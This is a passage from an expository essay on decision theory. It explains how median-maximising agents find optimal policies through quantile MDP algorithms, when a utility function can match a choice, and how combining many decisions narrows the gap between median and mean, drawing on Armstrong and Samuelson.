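The threshold result doesn't by itself help an agent find the best-median policy, since the agent has to know m* before it can write down the utility function. It could find m* by computing the median of every policy, but there may be far too many policies.

The agent can search over thresholds instead. For each level t, let p(t) be the highest probability with which any policy reaches t. Then m* is the largest t for which p(t) is at least one half. Some policy reaches m* with probability at least one half, and any policy that reached a higher level with that probability would have a median above m*.

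Finding p(t) for a given t is an ordinary expected-utility problem, so the agent can solve it by working backwards from the last step, with no conflict between its earlier and later preferences. If the outcome is a total that builds up over time, the agent's state has to include the running total, which determines how much more it needs to reach t. Subramani and colleagues list objectives that average some function of the total reward separately from ordinary Markov rewards. But once the state includes the running total, the step utility is an ordinary Markov reward, equal to 1 at the end if the total is at least t and 0 otherwise.

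Consider a game with two rounds. In each round, the agent takes either a safe 1 or a risk that pays 3 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. To find p(3), we start with the second round:

- *The total is 0.* The safe option can't bring it to 3, and the risk does so with probability 0.4.
- *The total is 1.* The safe option brings it only to 2, and the risk brings it to 4 with probability 0.4.
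- *The total is 3.* The agent has already reached the threshold, whatever it does next.

In the first round, the safe option leads to a total of 1, which gives a 0.4 chance of success. The risky option leads to a total of 3 with probability 0.4 and a total of 0 with probability 0.6, so its chance of success is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. The same method applies to the other thresholds.

| Threshold | A policy most likely to reach it | Chance |
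|---|---|---|
| 2 | Play safe twice | 1 |
| 3 | Take the risk, and take it again after a loss | 0.64 |
| 4 | Play safe, then take the risk | 0.4 |
| 6 | Take the risk twice | 0.16 |

The highest threshold the agent can reach with a probability of at least one half is 3. The agent should therefore take the risk in the first round and, if it loses, take it again. After a win, either option keeps the total at 3 or more, so two policies tie. Adding a term that increases in proportion to the total breaks the tie in favour of the risk, which gives an average total of 4.2 instead of 4. A term that levels off above 4 can favour the safe option.

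An agent that chooses by the median in each round does worse. The risk has a median of 0 and the safe option has a median of 1, so the agent plays safe twice and finishes with 2. A sophisticated median maximiser looks ahead but does no better. It knows that it will play safe in the second round, so taking the risk first would leave it with 4 with probability 0.4 and with 1 otherwise. That lottery has a median of 1, which is less than 2, so the agent plays safe from the start.

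There are only six policies to compare with two rounds, but more than three million with five, if we count every way of responding to past wins and losses. The total after five rounds can never be more than 15, so searching over thresholds takes much less computation than searching over policies.

### Algorithms that track the running total

Researchers have developed this procedure for *Markov decision processes*. In these problems, an agent repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

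Gilbert and colleagues speed up the search by using the fact that p(t) never increases with t. They test a threshold in the middle of the range, discard the half that can't contain the answer, and repeat. With a million possible totals, this takes about 20 tests. For each test, they work backwards through the problem, tracking the running total. They prove that this finds the best quantile to any chosen precision, or exactly if the set of possible totals is finite. They also show that at least one best policy involves no randomisation and depends only on the present state and the running total.

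The agent only has to rank complete histories from worst to best, so the method doesn't need numerical rewards. This is expected, since the rule depends on the order of outcomes alone. Gilbert and colleagues explicitly adopt resolute choice, because an agent that re-optimises at each step may end up with a dominated result.

One experiment compared the policy with the best 0.1-quantile to the best-mean policy in a random problem with 100 states and five steps. The best-mean policy was riskier and had only a low probability of earning a high reward. But the rewards had been adjusted to skew that policy's results, so the experiment illustrates a possible difference without showing how common it is.

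If the problem has no fixed end, the best policy may have to treat the same state differently at different times. In an example from the same paper, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. The other is a gamble that gives 1 and lets the agent continue with probability 0.1, and gives −1 and ends the game with probability 0.9. Each reward counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. The agent maximises the 0.95-quantile of its total reward, which is 1 if it ends the game at once, 0.1 if it always gambles, and 1.9 if it gambles once and then ends the game.

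Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, repeatedly improve a policy the agent already has. (In finance, a quantile is usually called "value at risk".) They compute the policy's quantile and then look for the policy most likely to exceed it. If the probability of exceeding it is high enough, the new policy has a higher quantile, and they repeat the process from there. Otherwise, the current policy is already the best. In the two-round game, suppose we start by playing safe twice, which has a median of 2. Another policy exceeds 2 with probability 0.64, so we switch to it and get a median of 3. No policy exceeds 3 with probability above 0.4, so we stop. Xia and Pan prove that this procedure always reaches a best policy after finitely many iterations.

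They report that their algorithm is much faster than solving a separate problem for every possible threshold, but that is a weak baseline. In their first set of tests, the objective was a quantile of the reward per step in the long run. With 100 states and 100 actions, their algorithm took 12 seconds and the baseline took 1,573. With 1,000 of each, their algorithm took 1,349 seconds, and they estimated that the baseline would take about 8.9 million seconds to try all 951,511 thresholds. A binary search like that of Gilbert and colleagues would need to try only about 20 of them, so most of the speedup comes from not trying every threshold.

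Xia and Pan also applied their algorithm to a small electricity network with renewable generation and a battery. The agent decides when to charge and discharge the battery, and its reward is the power the network sells to the main grid minus the power it buys. The best median they could achieve was −0.6, so even with the best policy the network typically bought more power than it sold.

Tracking the total takes a lot of computation when many totals are possible. If rewards are whole numbers of at most 3, the total after 50 rounds is at most 150. But if each round has its own irregular rewards, even two possible results per round can produce 2⁵⁰ different totals, or about a thousand trillion.

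### Algorithms that track an allowance for failure

*Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) tracks a quantile level instead of the running total. The level is the maximum probability with which the agent may still fall short of its goal. A median maximiser starts at 0.5. At each chance event, the agent assigns a new level to each possible result, so that the probability-weighted average of the new levels is no more than the current level.

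In the last round of our game, an agent with an allowance below 0.6 can guarantee only the safe 1. With an allowance of 0.6 or more, it can aim for 3, because the risk fails with probability 0.6. Suppose the agent takes the risk in the first round. Reserving an allowance of 0.6 for a loss uses 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the original 0.5. The remaining 0.14 provides an allowance of up to 0.14 / 0.4 = 0.35 for a win. The agent can then aim for a total of 0 + 3 = 3 after a loss and 3 + 1 = 4 after a win, so over the whole game it can aim for the smaller total, 3. If it plays safe in the first round, its allowance stays at 0.5 and it can aim for only 1 + 1 = 2.

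The example fits a pattern that Li and colleagues describe. The allowance falls after a good result, here from 0.5 to at most 0.35, and the agent becomes more cautious. It rises after a bad result, here to 0.6, and the agent becomes bolder. Li and colleagues connect this with the criticism that quantile objectives are inconsistent over time. The agent has to maximise some other quantile in the later rounds to carry out the best-median plan.

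One pass of their algorithm finds the best policy for every quantile at once. A decision-maker can then check how much the median would gain over that of the best-mean policy before giving up the mean. If the rewards are whole numbers no larger than R, the running time grows in proportion to

A × S × T × max(RT, S),

where A is the number of actions, S the number of states and T the number of steps. With ten actions, ten states, 50 steps and rewards up to 100, this comes to about 25 million. With other rewards, the cost can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and Li and colleagues suggest rounding the rewards or storing results for only a limited set of levels, such as 10,000.

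In Xia and Pan's tests on problems with a fixed number of steps, their method and Li and colleagues' method had similar average running times. Li and colleagues' times varied much more across random problems, with a standard deviation of 59.7 against 1.2.

All these methods assume that the agent knows the probabilities. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2024) gives a method that learns from experience instead. It replaces the division of the allowance with a random draw. To value an action, we draw the allowance for the next round uniformly between 0 and 1, and take the median of the resulting values. In our game, the last round is worth 1 if the draw is below 0.6 and 3 otherwise. After an initial risk, the imagined total is therefore 1 with probability 0.36, 3 with probability 0.24, 4 with probability 0.24 and 6 with probability 0.16. The median is 3, as before.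 Because this calculation needs only samples of what happens after each action, an agent can carry it out by trial and error.

Hau and colleagues prove that their learning method converges to an optimal policy. They describe it as the first method for quantiles to have such a guarantee without needing a model of the problem. Their experiments use problems small enough to list every state. An earlier method, from Gilbert and Weng's *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adjusts a policy gradually. Xia and Pan note that it can get stuck at a policy that small changes can't improve, even when a better one exists.

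Dividing an allowance in this way works for quantiles, but not for every measure of risk. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) corrected some technical errors in Li and colleagues' version and confirmed that the approach finds the best quantile. It also showed that a popular version of the approach fails for conditional value at risk, which is the average result in some worst fraction of cases, such as the worst tenth. Under that measure, a policy's value is set by the division that gives it the lowest score. The published algorithms let the agent choose its later actions separately for each possible division, which no actual policy can do, so they can overestimate what the agent can achieve. This problem doesn't arise for a median maximiser, because it chooses both the division and the actions. Algorithms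 that track the running total also avoid the problem for conditional value at risk.

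## Which other objectives can be matched by a utility function in this way?

Whether a utility function can match a choice from a finite menu depends on the chosen lottery and the rest of the menu, not on the objective behind the choice. Some utility function over outcomes gives the chosen lottery a higher expected utility than every other lottery on the menu exactly when the chosen lottery is not a mixture of the others. The step utility for a unique best-median policy is one such function.

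Half of the proof is the averaging argument we used for randomised policies, which shows that a mixture can't have a higher expected utility than every lottery in it. For the other half, we have to construct a utility function for any lottery L that isn't a mixture of the others.

We can draw the construction for the outcomes 0, 5 and 10 in the triangle used earlier. We stretch a rubber band around all the lotteries on the menu except L. The area inside it consists of the mixtures of those lotteries, and L is not one of them, so L lies outside. Let N be the point of that area nearest to L. We draw a line through N at right angles to the segment from N to L. No point of the area can lie on L's side of this line. If one did, the segment from N to that point would also lie in the area, and the points on it close to N would be nearer to L than N is. So the line separates L from the rest of the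 menu. For some utility function, the lines parallel to it join lotteries of equal expected utility, and L has a higher expected utility than any other lottery on the menu.

That function's value for each outcome is L's probability of the outcome minus N's. Suppose the menu contains A (10 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0), B (a sure 5) and a sure 0, and the agent chooses A. The mixtures of B and the sure 0 form one side of the triangle, and the mixture nearest to A pays 5 with probability 0.3.

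| Outcome | Chance under A | Chance under N | Difference, u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

With these utilities, A has an expected utility of 0.24, and B and the sure 0 each have −0.3. Apart from its scale and zero point, u is the step utility at 10. The same subtraction works for any finite number of outcomes.

In *Separation theorems and expected utilities* (1975), Peter Fishburn proved a more general result that also covers choices from several menus. In Lim and Strzalecki's statement of it, from *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (2026), we subtract each rejected lottery's probabilities from those of the lottery chosen over it, outcome by outcome. Some utility function gives every chosen lottery a strictly higher expected utility than the lotteries rejected for it exactly when no weighted average of these differences is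 zero at every outcome. On a single menu, such an average can be zero at every outcome only if the chosen lottery is a mixture of the rejected ones.

### When more money has to be better

The matching utility function may be strange. Suppose the menu contains A, B and a lottery C that pays 10 with probability 0.2, 5 with probability 0.5, and 0 otherwise. C isn't a mixture of A and B, so some utility function ranks it first. One such function is u(x) = −x, because C has the lowest mean of the three.

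No utility function that increases with money ranks C first. An even mixture of A and B pays at least 5 with probability 0.8 and pays 10 with probability 0.3, while the corresponding probabilities for C are 0.7 and 0.2. The mixture dominates C, so it has a higher expected utility than C for every increasing function, and therefore so does at least one of A and B.

According to a theorem in Border (2016), *Notes on selected topics in decision-making under uncertainty*, this is the only further obstacle. If a lottery isn't a mixture of the others, some strictly increasing utility function ranks it first unless a mixture of the others dominates it. Checking the other lotteries one at a time isn't enough, since neither A nor B dominates C by itself.

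### Several menus at once

Even if some utility function matches an agent's choice from each menu, there may be no single function that matches its choices from all of them. Border (1992), in *Revealed preference, stochastic dominance, and the expected utility hypothesis*, showed that if no increasing utility function fits an agent's choices, we can draw one of the menus at random, with suitable odds, so that a plan using only rejected options does at least as well. The plan's overall lottery then either dominates the agent's or is identical to it.

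A median maximiser may choose A over B, but choose a mixture of B with a sure 0 over the same mixture of A. If it faces the first menu with probability 0.375 and the second with probability 0.625, its choices give the same overall lottery as the options it rejected. These menus are the direct and risky situations that a commenter used against Armstrong, so the commenter's example is what the theorem predicts for this violation of independence.

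Lim and Strzalecki prove that a conflict never requires more choices than there are outcomes. With three outcomes, any set of choices that no utility function fits contains three or fewer that already conflict. The median maximiser's two choices are enough to produce a conflict.

On the other hand, a very long record of choices may contain no conflict. Lim and Strzalecki consider experiments that draw the prizes for each lottery at random from a continuous range. With probability one, no two lotteries then share a prize, so some utility function fits any answers the subjects give. In *choices13k*, a large data set of this kind, they found that none of the 4,741 subjects violated expected utility, and that no possible answers to those questions could have done so. A median maximiser would therefore also have passed. When utility was required to increase with money, 2,035 subjects faced questions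 on which they could have failed, and 414 did.

### The maximum of several expected utilities

Some objectives score each lottery by the highest expected utility that any function in a given family assigns to it. Any lottery chosen by such an objective also maximises expected utility for some function in the family. Let L be the chosen lottery and u a function that gives L its score. For any other lottery Q on the menu, the expected value of u is by definition at most Q's score, which is no higher than L's. So no lottery on the menu has a higher expected u than L, and if L's score is strictly the highest, its expected u is too. The argument also works for infinite menus.

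The median isn't a maximum of expected utilities. An even mixture of a sure 10 and a sure 0 has a median of 10, but a maximum of expected utilities can't be higher for a mixture than the average of its values for the components, which here is 5. However, a mixture's median is never higher than the highest median among its components, and this weaker property is enough on a finite menu. If an objective has this property and one lottery on the menu is strictly best, that lottery can't be a mixture of the others, so maximising the expected value of some utility function also selects it.

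The mean minus a multiple k of the variance is a maximum of expected utilities, although its formula doesn't look like one. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the average squared distance from any other number is larger. The score is therefore the highest value, over all numbers c, of the expectation of

x − k(x − c)².

The best c for the chosen lottery is that lottery's mean, so the matching utility function is a quadratic centred on that mean. A has a mean of 6 and a variance of 24, so the choice between A and B depends on k.

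| k | Score of A | Score of B | Choice | Centre of the quadratic | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.52 | 5 | A | 6 | 5.52 | 4.98 |
| 0.05 | 4.8 | 5 | B | 5 | 4.75 | 5 |

The chosen lottery's expected utility equals its score, and the other lottery's is slightly below its score.

A quadratic of this shape eventually turns downwards. With k = 0.05 and a centre of 5, it decreases beyond 15 coins. The objective can also fall when payoffs rise. A sure 5 scores 5, but a lottery that pays 5 with probability 0.9 and 45 with probability 0.1 scores only 1.8, because its variance is 144. The lottery dominates the sure 5, so no increasing utility function could match this ranking.

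The mean minus the standard deviation, which also violated independence earlier, has a match too. If the chosen lottery has mean m and standard deviation s, the utility function is

x − (x − m)²/(2s) − s/2.

For example, the rule preferred a 0.8 chance of 10 to a sure 3. With m = 8 and s = 4, the gamble has an expected utility of 4, equal to its score, and the sure 3 has an expected utility of about −2.1. If the chosen option is a sure thing, s is 0 and we can't divide by it, but on a finite menu, replacing s with a small enough positive number gives a match.

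### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, the average result in a chosen worst fraction of cases, is also a maximum of expected utilities. If that fraction is 20 per cent, a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1 scores 0, because its worst fifth is half −10 and half 10. A sure 4 scores 4, so the agent chooses it, although the gamble has a mean of 8.

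In 2000, R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula that gives this score as the highest value, over all numbers t, of the expectation of

t − 5·max(0, t − x).

The 5 is 1 divided by the fraction 0.2. Raising t by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts five times that amount multiplied by the chance of finishing below t. This increases the total until that chance reaches 0.2. At that point, the second term is the average shortfall from t over the worst fifth of cases. Subtracting it from t leaves the average result in those cases.

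| t | Expected value for the gamble | Value for a sure 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 4 | −3 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | −20 |
| 12 | −8 | −28 |

The highest number in each column is that option's score. Since the agent chooses the sure 4, the matching utility function is the one with t = 4, namely 4 − 5·max(0, 4 − x). This function has a kink at 4, where each coin short of 4 lowers utility by five units and coins beyond 4 add nothing. The gamble's expected utility is −3, and the sure 4 has a utility of 4.

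The gamble's expected utility of −3 is well below its score of 0, and this can affect the ranking of the rejected options. Suppose we add a lottery that pays 4 with probability 0.92 and −12 with probability 0.08. Its score and expected utility are both −2.4, so the objective ranks it last, but the kinked function ranks it second, above the gamble. If the sure 4 is then removed, an agent that keeps using the kinked function takes the lottery, while one that follows the objective takes the gamble.

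The agent can also use the formula to find its best policy. As in the search over thresholds for the median, it can solve an ordinary expected-utility problem for each t, then keep the t that gives the best result. This works because the agent is maximising over both policies and values of t, and it can do so in either order.

### Investors in a market

The step utility for the median jumps at its threshold, so an agent with that utility will sometimes seek risk. In some settings, we can match a median maximiser with a utility function under which an agent never seeks risk.

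Suppose there are three equally likely states. A claim to one coin costs 0.5 if it pays in the first state, 0.3 in the second and 0.2 in the third. A median maximiser that has 10 to spend and can't go into debt needs a good result in only two states. It buys 20 coins in each of the two cheaper states and nothing in the first, for a median of 20. An agent that maximises expected utility with the utility function min(x, 20) makes the same purchase. Each coin up to 20 is worth the same to it in every state, so it buys the cheapest coins first and runs out of money when it has 20 in both of the cheaper states. The function min(x, 20) is *concave*, meaning that an extra coin never adds more utility than the one before.

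Bernard, Chen and Vanduffel (2013), in *Rationalizing Investors Choice*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume a market with no trading costs and a continuous range of states, and an investor who cares only about the distribution of final wealth and respects stochastic dominance. Such an investor puts larger payoffs in cheaper states, since any other arrangement would cost more for the same distribution. We can then choose a utility function whose slope at each payoff matches the price of the state in which the investor receives it. Larger payoffs go with lower prices, so the slope falls as the payoff rises and the function is concave. Earlier proofs had to assume that the investor dislikes extra spread in final wealth.

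In the three-state example, many concave functions fit. With a continuous range of states, only one does, up to scale and zero point, and Bernard and colleagues propose using it to measure an investor's aversion to risk. This measure needs careful interpretation, because an investor who follows cumulative prospect theory, a descriptive theory of choice, may seek risk when facing losses, yet the theorem still assigns this investor a concave utility function. The function describes what the investor buys in this market, but may not correctly predict which gambles the investor would accept elsewhere. Bernard and colleagues say they don't mean to dispense with rival theories, which researchers developed mainly to compare gambles.

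The matching utility function also depends on the budget. With 20 to spend, the median maximiser buys 40 coins in each of the two cheaper states. An agent whose utility still levels off at 20 coins buys 20 coins in each of the three states.

### The mother's coin toss

No utility function strictly matches the preferences of the mother who would rather toss a coin than give her one treat to either Abigail or Benjamin outright. If the outcomes are "Abigail gets the treat" and "Benjamin gets the treat", the toss is an even mixture of her other two options. Its expected utility is halfway between the utilities of the two outcomes, so it can't be higher than both. The closest match gives the outcomes equal utility, which makes her indifferent between all three options.

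The economist Peter Diamond used a similar case in 1967 to criticise using expected utility to judge social arrangements, and Machina later turned it into the story of the mother. The problem also arises with a biased coin. If the only coin available favours Abigail by 70 to 30, and the mother prefers tossing it to choosing a child herself, the toss is still a mixture of the other options.

The missing match depends on the menu, however. If the mother can only toss the coin or give the treat to Abigail, a utility function that favours Benjamin ranks the toss first. If she can only toss the coin or give the treat to Benjamin, a function that favours Abigail does so. Only when both children are available outright does every function fail. (Counting the way she chose as part of the outcome would restore a match.)

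A simple objective for the mother is to maximise the smaller of the two children's chances of getting the treat. Each chance is the expected value of a utility function that equals 1 if that child gets the treat and 0 otherwise, so her objective is the minimum of two expected utilities, rather than the maximum. Under this kind of objective, a mixture can score higher than any of the options being mixed. *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space* (Cerreia-Vioglio, 2009) links a preference for mixing to pessimism and to a lack of confidence about how to value the outcomes or about one's own future tastes.

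An agent of this cautious kind might choose C from the menu of A, B and C. Suppose it can't decide between two utility functions. One assigns 1 to any result of 5 or more and 0 to anything less, and the other assigns 3.5 to a result of 10 and 0 to anything else. The agent scores each lottery by the lower of the two expected utilities, which is 0.6 for A, 0 for B and 0.7 for C. Neither function ever assigns less value to more money, but every utility function that ranks C first sometimes does. If we replace C with an even mixture of A and B, the agent scores the mixture at 0.8 and prefers it to both A and B. No utility function over money ranks the mixture above both.

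### Local utility functions

We can also relate these objectives to expected utility by considering small changes to a lottery. In Machina's drawing of the triangle for an agent that violates independence, the lines that join equally good lotteries are curved. If an objective is smooth, a small enough piece of such a curve is almost straight, and nearby curves are almost parallel to it. The agent therefore ranks lotteries close to any given lottery almost as an expected-utility maximiser would.

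Machina developed this idea in a 1982 article. If V is a smooth objective and L a lottery, there is a *local utility function* u at L such that, for any lottery Q close to L,

V(Q) − V(L) ≈ the expected u of Q − the expected u of L.

The function usually changes from one lottery to another. For the mean minus k times the variance, the local utility function at L is the same quadratic as before, centred on L's mean. Take k = 0.05 and start from B, the sure 5. If we move a share w of the probability from B to A, the objective becomes

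5 − 0.25w + 0.05w².

The quadratic centred on 5 gives 5 − 0.25w. The two differ by 0.0005 at w = 0.1 and by 0.05 at w = 1, where A has replaced B completely.

If all of an objective's local utility functions share a property, we can draw conclusions about the whole objective. If they all increase with money, the agent never prefers a dominated lottery, because we can get from the dominated lottery to the dominating one in many small steps, each of which raises expected utility under the local utility function at that point. By the same reasoning, if they are all concave, the agent dislikes any increase in risk that leaves the mean unchanged. Much of what economists know about expected utility therefore carries over to agents that violate independence.

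We can't infer how an agent ranks distant lotteries from a single local utility function. Suppose the mother maximises the product of the two children's chances, which is a smooth objective. At a toss that gives Abigail a 0.4 chance, the product is 0.24, and raising her chance slightly would increase it. The local utility function at that toss therefore assigns a higher utility to Abigail getting the treat, so giving it to her outright has a higher expected utility than the toss. But the mother prefers the toss, because giving Abigail the treat outright would reduce the product to 0. If her only options are this toss and giving the treat outright to either child, she chooses the toss, which doesn't maximise the expected value of her local utility function there.

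This can't happen if the menu includes every mixture of its lotteries. If L is best on such a menu and the objective is smooth, a small move from L towards any other lottery on the menu can't improve the objective, so none of them has a higher expected u than L. Some may still tie with L. For example, if the mother can choose a toss of any bias, she chooses a fair one, but the local utility function at the fair toss gives the two children equal utility, so every toss has the same expected utility.

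The median isn't smooth, but it has something like a local utility function at some lotteries. Suppose a lottery pays any amount between 0 and 10 with equal density, so its median is 5. Mixing in a small probability w of a sure 6 raises the median by about 5w, and so does mixing in a sure 100. Mixing in a sure 2 lowers it by about 5w. A small change therefore matters only through the probability it moves across the median, so the local utility function is a step at 5. This approach fails when only a few outcomes are possible, as in the choice between A and B, because most small changes in the probabilities leave the median where it was and the rest make it jump to another outcome.

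## Do the median and the mean choose alike when many decisions are combined?

A median maximiser and a mean maximiser make nearly the same choices if they commit to many decisions in advance, the gains are added together, the risks are independent and no single stake is much larger than the rest. The total is then rarely far from its mean, so its median is close to its mean. If gains compound instead, a median maximiser tends to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, and its mean wealth can be far below the highest mean available.

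### How far apart the mean and the median can be

The mean and median of a lottery never differ by more than one standard deviation. Let X be the outcome, μ its mean, m its median and σ its standard deviation, and write E for an average over outcomes. Then

|μ − m| ≤ E|X − m| ≤ E|X − μ| ≤ σ.

The first inequality holds because μ − m is the average of X − m, in which outcomes above m partly cancel those below it. Nothing cancels in the average distance from m, because distances are never negative.

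The second holds because no number has a smaller average distance from the outcomes than the median m. If we move the reference point up from m, it moves away from every outcome at or below m, and these together have probability at least one half. It can move closer only to outcomes above m, which together have probability at most one half, so the average distance can't fall. The same argument works for moving down.

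The third holds because the average of some distances is never more than the square root of their average square.

Armstrong uses this bound in *Median utility rather than mean?* and points out that the mean absolute deviation, E|X − μ|, gives a tighter limit than the standard deviation. For the lottery that pays 64 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, the median exceeds the mean by 25.6, while the mean absolute deviation is 30.7 and the standard deviation is 31.4. The gap can equal the bound. For example, a fair coin that pays 100 or 0 has a mean of 50, a median of 100 and a standard deviation of 50.

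We can now limit how much an agent loses on average by following the median. Let M be the best-median policy and H the best-mean policy. M's mean is at least its median minus σ(M). M's median is at least H's median, which is at least H's mean minus σ(H). Therefore

mean of M ≥ mean of H − σ(M) − σ(H).

For a single decision, this bound may not limit the loss much. Among the three lotteries in the first section, the median maximiser chooses one with a mean of 38.4 when another has a mean of 98.1. It loses 59.7, while the bound allows a loss of up to 299.

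The limit becomes useful with many independent decisions, because their variances add. If each decision has a standard deviation of at most K, the total of n decisions has a standard deviation of at most K√n. The mean of the best-median policy is then at most 2K√n below the highest possible mean, or 2K/√n per decision. With K = 10, the gap per decision is at most 20 for one decision, 2 for a hundred, and 0.2 for ten thousand.

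The agent must make all the decisions before it sees any results. If it can respond to results, the decisions are no longer independent, and the total may have a much larger standard deviation. Suppose the agent may throw away all its winnings at the end. Under a policy of discarding them whenever the total is below the median, the median is the same as if the agent always kept the money, but the mean can fall by almost half. Tie-breaking rules that exclude dominated policies would exclude this one.

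### A deal refused once and accepted many times

Armstrong illustrated the effect of combining decisions with a deal in which an agent pays for a chance of winning 1. The agent may take as many independent deals as it is offered. If the price is 0.3 and the chance of winning is 0.4, each deal gains 0.1 on average.

Suppose each deal costs 0.3 and independently pays 1 with probability 0.4. A median maximiser refuses a single deal, because it would probably lose 0.3. If it takes two, it wins at least once with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, and one win leaves it with 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The median outcome for the pair is therefore 0.4, so the agent takes both.

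| Deals offered | Deals taken | Median of the total | Mean of the total | Mean if it took them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 9 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 99 | 10.3 | 9.9 | 10 |

The agent refuses a few deals because the number of wins must be a whole number. The median number of wins is 40 with 99 deals and still 40 with 100, so the 100th deal adds its price without raising the median number of wins. At this price and chance of winning, the agent never refuses more than two deals. Armstrong's more cautious general estimate allows up to ten refusals here, and an average loss of less than 1 in total.

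The agent also stops taking bad deals after the first. If the chance of winning is 0.6 and the price is 0.9, each deal loses 0.3 on average. A median maximiser offered one such deal takes it, because it will probably gain 0.1. If it is offered a hundred, it takes only one, since two deals would cost 1.8 and probably bring in no more than 1.

### Armstrong's argument from 2009

Six years before he proposed the median rule, Armstrong used the same effect to argue that an agent without the independence axiom should still maximise expected utility in most situations. He kept completeness, transitivity and continuity, assumed that a measure of utility was given in advance, and replaced independence with two conditions:

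- *A standard-deviation bound*: for every ε above 0 there is some δ above 0 such that the agent prefers any lottery with a positive mean μ and a standard deviation below δμ to a sure (1 − ε)μ.
- *No love of risk*: the agent never prefers a lottery with a positive mean μ to a sure μ.

A lottery that is almost certain to give about μ must be worth almost μ, and no lottery is worth more than its mean.

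Suppose the agent is offered n independent lotteries, each with mean β and a standard deviation below K. If it takes them all, the total has a mean of nβ and a standard deviation below K√n. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is then below K/(β√n), which falls below δ once n is large enough. The agent then values the whole collection above a guaranteed (1 − ε)nβ. If it refused more than a fraction ε of the lotteries, the rest would have a mean below (1 − ε)nβ and would be worth no more than that, so it must accept nearly all of them. Armstrong extended the proof to lotteries with different means, as long as every mean is above some fixed positive number. The agent must then accept lotteries that make up nearly all of the total mean.

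The mean minus the standard deviation meets both conditions, although it violates independence. To an agent with this objective, m of the deals at 0.3 are worth about 0.1m − 0.49√m, which is negative below 24 deals and positive above. The agent therefore takes every deal if more than 24 are on offer and refuses them all if fewer are. The general proof is much less precise, and guarantees that this agent takes 90 per cent of the deals only if the number on offer is above 2,400.

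The median meets the first condition, because it is never more than one standard deviation below the mean. It fails the second, since a 0.6 chance of 10 and otherwise 0 has a median of 10 and a mean of 6. But the median is also never more than one standard deviation above the mean, so a slightly different proof gives the same conclusion for a median maximiser.

The argument is about the mean of a measure chosen beforehand, not the utility function that von Neumann and Morgenstern construct from an agent's choices. Armstrong added a note making this explicit after readers questioned it. This matters because an agent can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and still never come to maximise mean money.

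### Samuelson's colleague

The economist Paul Samuelson described such an agent in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). Over lunch, he had offered his colleagues a coin-toss bet in which they would either win 200 dollars or lose 100. One refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take a hundred such bets. He would then come out ahead if he won at least 34 of them, and the chance of that is above 99 per cent.

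Samuelson called this a fallacy. He proved that if an expected-utility maximiser would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth it might reach, it must also refuse any sequence of such bets. Suppose it has agreed to a hundred bets and has finished 99 of them. Whatever its wealth by then, it would refuse the last one if it could, so it prefers 99 bets to a hundred. By the same reasoning it prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

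For example, an agent might have a utility of 1 − e^(−x/100) for a gain of x dollars, where e is about 2.718. Such an agent judges a bet the same way at every level of wealth. It finds one of Samuelson's bets as bad as a sure loss of about 35 dollars, and a hundred of them as bad as a sure loss of about 3,550 dollars, even though the hundred bets gain 5,000 dollars on average. Large losses are very unlikely, but their utility is so low that they outweigh all the other outcomes.

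This agent satisfies independence but violates Armstrong's standard-deviation bound. After enough bets, the standard deviation is a tiny fraction of the mean, yet the agent still prefers nothing to the bets. Armstrong's first condition therefore restricts an agent's attitudes to improbable disasters, and a median maximiser meets it by ignoring them.

A median maximiser behaves much like Samuelson's colleague. If each toss wins with probability 0.49, it refuses one toss, which has a median of −100, and accepts a hundred, which have a median of 4,700. Samuelson's theorem assumes expected utility, so it doesn't show that this is inconsistent. The last step of his argument also requires the agent to reconsider after 99 bets, when only one remains, and a median maximiser that has chosen a policy for all 100 bets doesn't reconsider.

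Samuelson considered agents that care about probabilities of success. He examined the rule of choosing whichever of two options is more likely to leave the agent better off, and showed that it can produce circular preferences. Suppose X gains 1 with probability 0.51 and loses 10 otherwise, Y changes nothing, and Z loses 1 with probability 0.51 and gains 10 otherwise. X beats Y with probability 0.51, and Y beats Z with the same probability. But if X and Z are independent, Z beats X unless X gains 1 and Z loses 1, which has a probability of about 0.26. The median rule avoids the circle because it ranks each lottery by a single number, its median, which is 1 for X, 0 for Y and −1 for Z.

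His theorem also applies to fewer people than it may seem. In a footnote he warned that a long sequence of bets can be worth taking if single bets become acceptable at higher wealth and losses at lower wealth aren't infinitely bad. Ross (1999) went further and argued that accepting long sequences of good bets is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual". For example, someone with more than 200 dollars who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth accepts even a single Samuelson bet.

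According to Samuelson, his colleague should have asked to divide the risk instead of adding to it. A hundred bets that each win 2 dollars or lose 1 dollar have a mean of 50 and very little risk. The agent who would have paid 3,550 to avoid the large bets values these small ones at about 49. Samuelson says insurance works the same way. A company that insures twice as many ships doubles its largest possible loss, and each owner becomes safer only if more owners share that loss.

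### When combining decisions doesn't help

If all the decisions depend on the same event, combining them does not change their relative risk. A hundred deals at 0.3 decided by a single draw are equivalent to one deal at a hundred times the scale. Their median is −30, so a median maximiser refuses them all.

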